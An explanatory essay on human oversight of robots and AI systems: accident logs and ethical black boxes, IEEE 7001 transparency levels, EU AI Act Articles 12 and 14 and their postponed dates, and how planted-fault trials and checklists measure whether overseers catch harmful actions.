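Designers can easily leave what the screen showed out of the log, because they think of a log as a record of the machine. In this case, the robot had the picture but the leader never saw it. A log of the robot's data alone would make her look careless, and could put her in the position Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, calls for the same kind of record in hospitals. Six months after a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, the hospital should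 be able to show what the clinician saw, including the confidence score, and which version of the model produced the recommendation.

Supervisors usually fail by not doing something, an omission that Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, call an "unevent". They recommend testing each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. The record can establish that a supervisor failed to press stop only if it shows that an alert appeared, that the button worked and that nobody pressed it. A log that records only button presses can't show whether the supervisor chose not to intervene or never saw the alert.

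In a fictional example, an elderly woman named Rose falls at home and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot had lost contact with the hub linking it to the home's sensors, and had repeatedly asked for help aloud. Rose was the only person likely to hear it, and she probably didn't understand the requests. The investigators recommend that the robot alert a maintenance engineer over a backup link instead. A record of requests therefore needs to include who received each one.

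### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores what the robot sensed, how it moved, what it decided and, ideally, why, with the date and time of each entry. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot.

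When a recorder's storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A 30-second recorder used for the slab 14 lift would lose the leader's approval long before the five-minute lift ended. Requests and answers take up little space, so a robot could store them separately and keep them for much longer.

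The draft is a useful format but requires little. Each operational entry must include times and a checksum, a number calculated from the data to reveal accidental damage. The fields for sensor readings, movements, decisions and reasons are optional. The draft has no dedicated field for an overseer's screen, although the 2020 paper had listed screen output and touches among the things to record. A manufacturer could record these in a field reserved for its own use. The checksum also gives little protection against tampering, because someone who altered an entry could calculate a new checksum.

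*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes also recording the internal states of the ethical governor in a robot with explicit moral rules, so that investigators can find exactly why it made a wrong decision. This would work well for Arkin's governor, which can identify the constraint that blocked an attack. The internal states of a large neural network would be much harder to interpret.

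In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested a recorder by staging an accident with volunteers. In the story, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton to lift boxes gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, who goes home hurt. The worker carries on without waiting for a replacement supervisor, and a box falls on him. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen any of this, interviewed the participants and studied the recorder's log, which was designed to store 12 readings every second.

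All the readings had dropped to zero when the box fell, so the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it. The investigators couldn't establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but it was missing that day's muscle sensor data because of a fault. They learned from the interviews that there had been no supervisor, which was the most important fact about oversight.

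One staged accident with such an obvious fault can't show how a recorder would perform in a harder case. But the method is a good way to test any record, because it shows how much people who weren't there can reconstruct from it, including what the overseer saw.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

Different people need different information about a robot. IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, sets levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the association has since ratified it. Level 0 means no transparency. For robots, the levels for two of the groups are roughly as follows.

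| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive simulation | A log stores sensor inputs, user commands and movements, with times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
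| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if...?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers provide tools for visualising the log |

An assessor checks whether each feature is present. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a printed manual could be enough. The drafters say that a bare claim of compliance would therefore be misleading, and that a manufacturer should list the robot's level for each group. In their example, a company planning a cleaning robot for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators, explaining that level 4 is unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

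A robot that asks people to approve risky actions should reach at least level 4 for investigators, because they need to compare its reasons with those it gave the approver. Even level 5 doesn't specifically require a record of what the approver's screen showed. The levels also don't treat overseers as a separate group, and if overseers count as users, a robot could reach level 4 without warning them what it is about to do.

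### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires that people be able to oversee AI systems classified as high-risk effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider, which sells the system, can build them in or specify them for the deployer, which uses it. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

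| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | How quickly they must notice a fault |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Whether awareness has to change their decisions |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | How often they may get it wrong |
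| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether they have the evidence to know when they should |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | How soon it must halt, and what is safe for a machine such as an insulin pump |

A supervisor with a stop button can satisfy this list, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a human in the loop. It does require one for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

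*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) compares the list with its own conditions for effective oversight. These include the ability to influence the system, the knowledge to do so, self-control and suitable intentions. No manufacturer can build the last two into a robot. The Tempe driver had a brake pedal and could have seen the road clearly, but she was looking down.

### Article 12 and the postponed dates

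Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out. The log must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified each match. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. A surgical robot's manufacturer could therefore leave what the surgeon's screen showed out of the log, unless its own risk assessment shows that investigators would need it.

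Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also changed which machines they cover.

| System | How the duties reach it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed high-risk uses, such as a patrol robot that identifies faces | Articles 12 and 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |
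| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including some surgical robots | Articles 12 and 14 directly, unless equivalent product rules replace parts of them | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial robots and other machinery with high-risk AI | Matching requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and drones | The laws for their own sectors | No single date |
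| Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Excluded | Never |

Lawmakers removed machinery from the list of products the AI Act will cover from August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, although the same article earlier gives machinery as an example of such a product. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the AI requirements come later, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. EUROGIP says the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

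Older designs are also exempt. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a surgical robot before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals could still be buying robots without Article 12 logs well into the 2030s. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Measuring what an overseer adds

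A tester can plant faults to find out whether an operator would press the stop button in time, which a complete log and a working button don't show. For example, the operator at the chemical plant could supervise a simulation of the robot that closes valves, on a normal shift and without knowing when faults will occur. Some faults should be ones the robot is confident about, and some should produce no alert. The tester should also include correct actions that look odd, because otherwise an operator could score well by stopping everything unusual.

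Four measurements matter:

- the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops in time
- the time from the start of the fault until the robot reaches a safe state
- wrong interventions, the share of good actions that the overseer stops
- wrong approvals, the share of harmful requests that an approver accepts.

Testers should measure the operator's response time from the start of the fault, because measuring from the alert would leave out any delay in the alert and make the operator look faster. A stop that comes after the harm should count as a miss. To see how much the operator adds, testers should run the same cases without the operator and with every automatic safeguard switched on. If Uber had compared its driver with a car whose emergency braking was disabled, she would have seemed more useful than she was.

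Suppose 10 of 1,000 valve closures are harmful, and the operator stops 6 of these but also stops 40 good ones. The detection rate is 60% (6 of 10), and the rate of wrong interventions is about 4% (40 of 990). Only 6 of the 46 stops are right. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because it falls from 99% for the robot alone to 95.6% with the operator, even though the operator stops most of the harmful closures.

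Whether the operator is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a harmful closure costs €5,000, stopping a good one costs €200, and the operator's time costs €3,000.

| | Robot alone | Robot with operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful closures carried out | 10, costing €50,000 | 4, costing €20,000 |
| Good closures stopped | 0 | 40, costing €8,000 |
| Operator's time | €0 | €3,000 |
| Total | €50,000 | €31,000 |

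The operator saves €19,000. If a harmful closure cost less than about €1,830, the plant would do better without the operator. A robot that made fewer harmful closures could also reverse the result. If only 2 closures in 1,000 were harmful and the operator's two rates stayed the same, the operator would prevent about €6,000 of harm at a cost of about €11,000. The comparison leaves out any value in having a person answerable for the closures.

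### How few faults a short trial contains

If 10 in every 1,000 actions are harmful, a trial of 100 actions has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. Even the full 1,000 actions give only a rough estimate of the operator's detection rate. If the operator stops 6 of the 10 harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 26% to 88%. The estimate of wrong interventions is much more precise, at roughly 3% to 5.5%, because the trial contains 990 good actions.

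A perfect score on ten faults doesn't prove much either, because an operator who misses one fault in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. If the operator stops 60 faults out of 100, the interval for the catch rate narrows to about 50% to 70%. Waiting for 100 faults to occur naturally takes about 10,000 actions if one action in 100 is harmful, and about a million if one in 10,000 is.

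Planting extra faults makes the trial shorter, but people find a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the trial will probably overstate how well operators detect faults in normal use. The tester can run the trial at two or three fault rates to see how quickly detection falls as faults become rarer. The tester also needs several operators, because showing 100 faults to one person measures only that person's performance.

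### Checklists or trials

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect testing under Article 14 to fall between checklists and trials of this kind. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a company can pass even if its overseers are ineffective. Nobody can write a complete checklist either, because there is always more to specify, such as the overseer's skills or the length of shifts.

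Trials measure whether people catch errors, but they need time, money and specialists in human behaviour. Results from one setting may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat the trials. Langer and colleagues add that some requirements have no agreed standard to test against. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, and it is hard to measure whether someone understands a system's limits. Without concrete standards, small firms may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply, while others could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

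Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, call for clear procedures for human intervention and review but set no pass mark in that requirement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) has assessors confirm that an operator can take control at any time. It also has them assess whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor can check the controls in minutes, but would need something like a trial to assess the operators' ability properly.

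Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running a trial when a checklist gives unclear results. Waiting for unclear results would miss some of the worst cases. A checklist would have given clear results on many basic items for Uber's test car, because its trained driver could brake or steer at any time and was banned from using a phone. It would be safer to require a trial whenever a missed fault could kill or seriously injure someone, even if the checklist results are good.

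Right answers are also easier to define for many robots than for the hiring and credit systems that Langer and colleagues mention. Testers can agree on whether a drone hit a dummy and how long it took to stop. They may still disagree about whether a rescue leader should have approved a risky lift, so trials of approvers should rely mainly on cases with a clear answer.

Trials can mislead too. A manufacturer could choose easy faults or train its overseers on the ones in the test, so an independent tester should choose the faults and keep them secret. The provider's staff may also perform better than a hospital's, so the deployer needs to test the people who will do the job. After that, ordinary logs can show how often overseers stop good actions, but they will undercount missed faults because some harm goes unnoticed. A software update can change which mistakes the robot makes, so the 60%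 detection rate holds only for the version the plant tested.
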